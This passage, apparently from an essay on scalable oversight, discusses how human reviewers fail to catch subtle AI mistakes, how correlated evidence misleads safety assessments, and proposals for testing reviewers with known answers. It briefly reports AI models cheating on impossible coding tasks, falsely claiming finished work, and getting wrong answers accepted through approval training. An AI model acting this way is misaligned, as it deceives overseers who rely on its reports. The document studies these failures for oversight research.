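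The reviewers also caught 86.5% of the original mistakes but would catch only about 38% of the remaining ones. A predictor of their errors trained on the original mistakes would therefore greatly overestimate how many of the remaining mistakes they would catch. Something similar happens in debate when the hard questions become 50 times as common, but here the hard cases become more common without a debater seeking them out.

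The paper adds that an AI's mistakes may not resemble human ones. For example, a research AI might write a test for deceptive behaviour and name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the AI under test. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it. A model of human error trained on human work would have no examples of such a mistake and no data on how often people overlook it.

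Reviewers may also combine the evidence wrongly, even when each part is sound. Suppose ten papers each indicate that a new AI is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their flaws are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%. The paper argues that existing oversight methods don't handle this well. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into steps of a deductive argument, while a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that are related in complicated ways.

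The argument doesn't establish how large these effects are. The paper cites recent models that cheat on impossible coding tasks or claim to have finished work that they haven't, but by its own account people can currently catch many such errors fairly easily. The experiment by Wen and colleagues supports the argument more directly, because training a model on human approval made people accept more wrong answers. But better reviewers would also eliminate some of the subtle mistakes. The outcome depends on whether reviewers improve faster than the remaining mistakes become harder to find.

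To study this, the paper proposes tests in which the researchers know the answer but the reviewers don't. Non-experts could review work that experts can easily judge, much as in Recchia and colleagues' experiment. Or an AI could attempt research problems that scientists solved after its training data ended. Researchers could also tell an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers, then record which errors reviewers miss. Such tests can reveal which methods fail, but a method that passes could still fail on questions that even experts can't check.

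### What cognitive science could measure

The psychology of the reviewers has received less attention than the AI systems. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, call for a research programme on five weaknesses of human supervision:

- People's judgements are biased and depend on context.
- People hold different and contested values.
- They have limited attention and can review only so much.
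- They are limited in how well they can reason about what would have happened otherwise.
- They can't verify work that is beyond their expertise.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had made a similar appeal in 2019. In their workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask what human feedback measures and how to correct for its biases. They note that psychologists have documented several distortions that probably affect the ratings used to train AI. For example, an irrelevant third option can change which of two answers people prefer. Researchers have rarely applied these findings to ratings of long written answers.

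Like the prison-guard experiment, some of this work could reveal errors without ground truth. Suppose people give opposite answers to two equivalent wordings of a yes-or-no question 10% of the time. One of the two answers must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 5%, whichever answer is correct. Experiments like this could show that a proposed ε is too low, but not that it is high enough, because they miss cases where people give the same wrong answer to both wordings.
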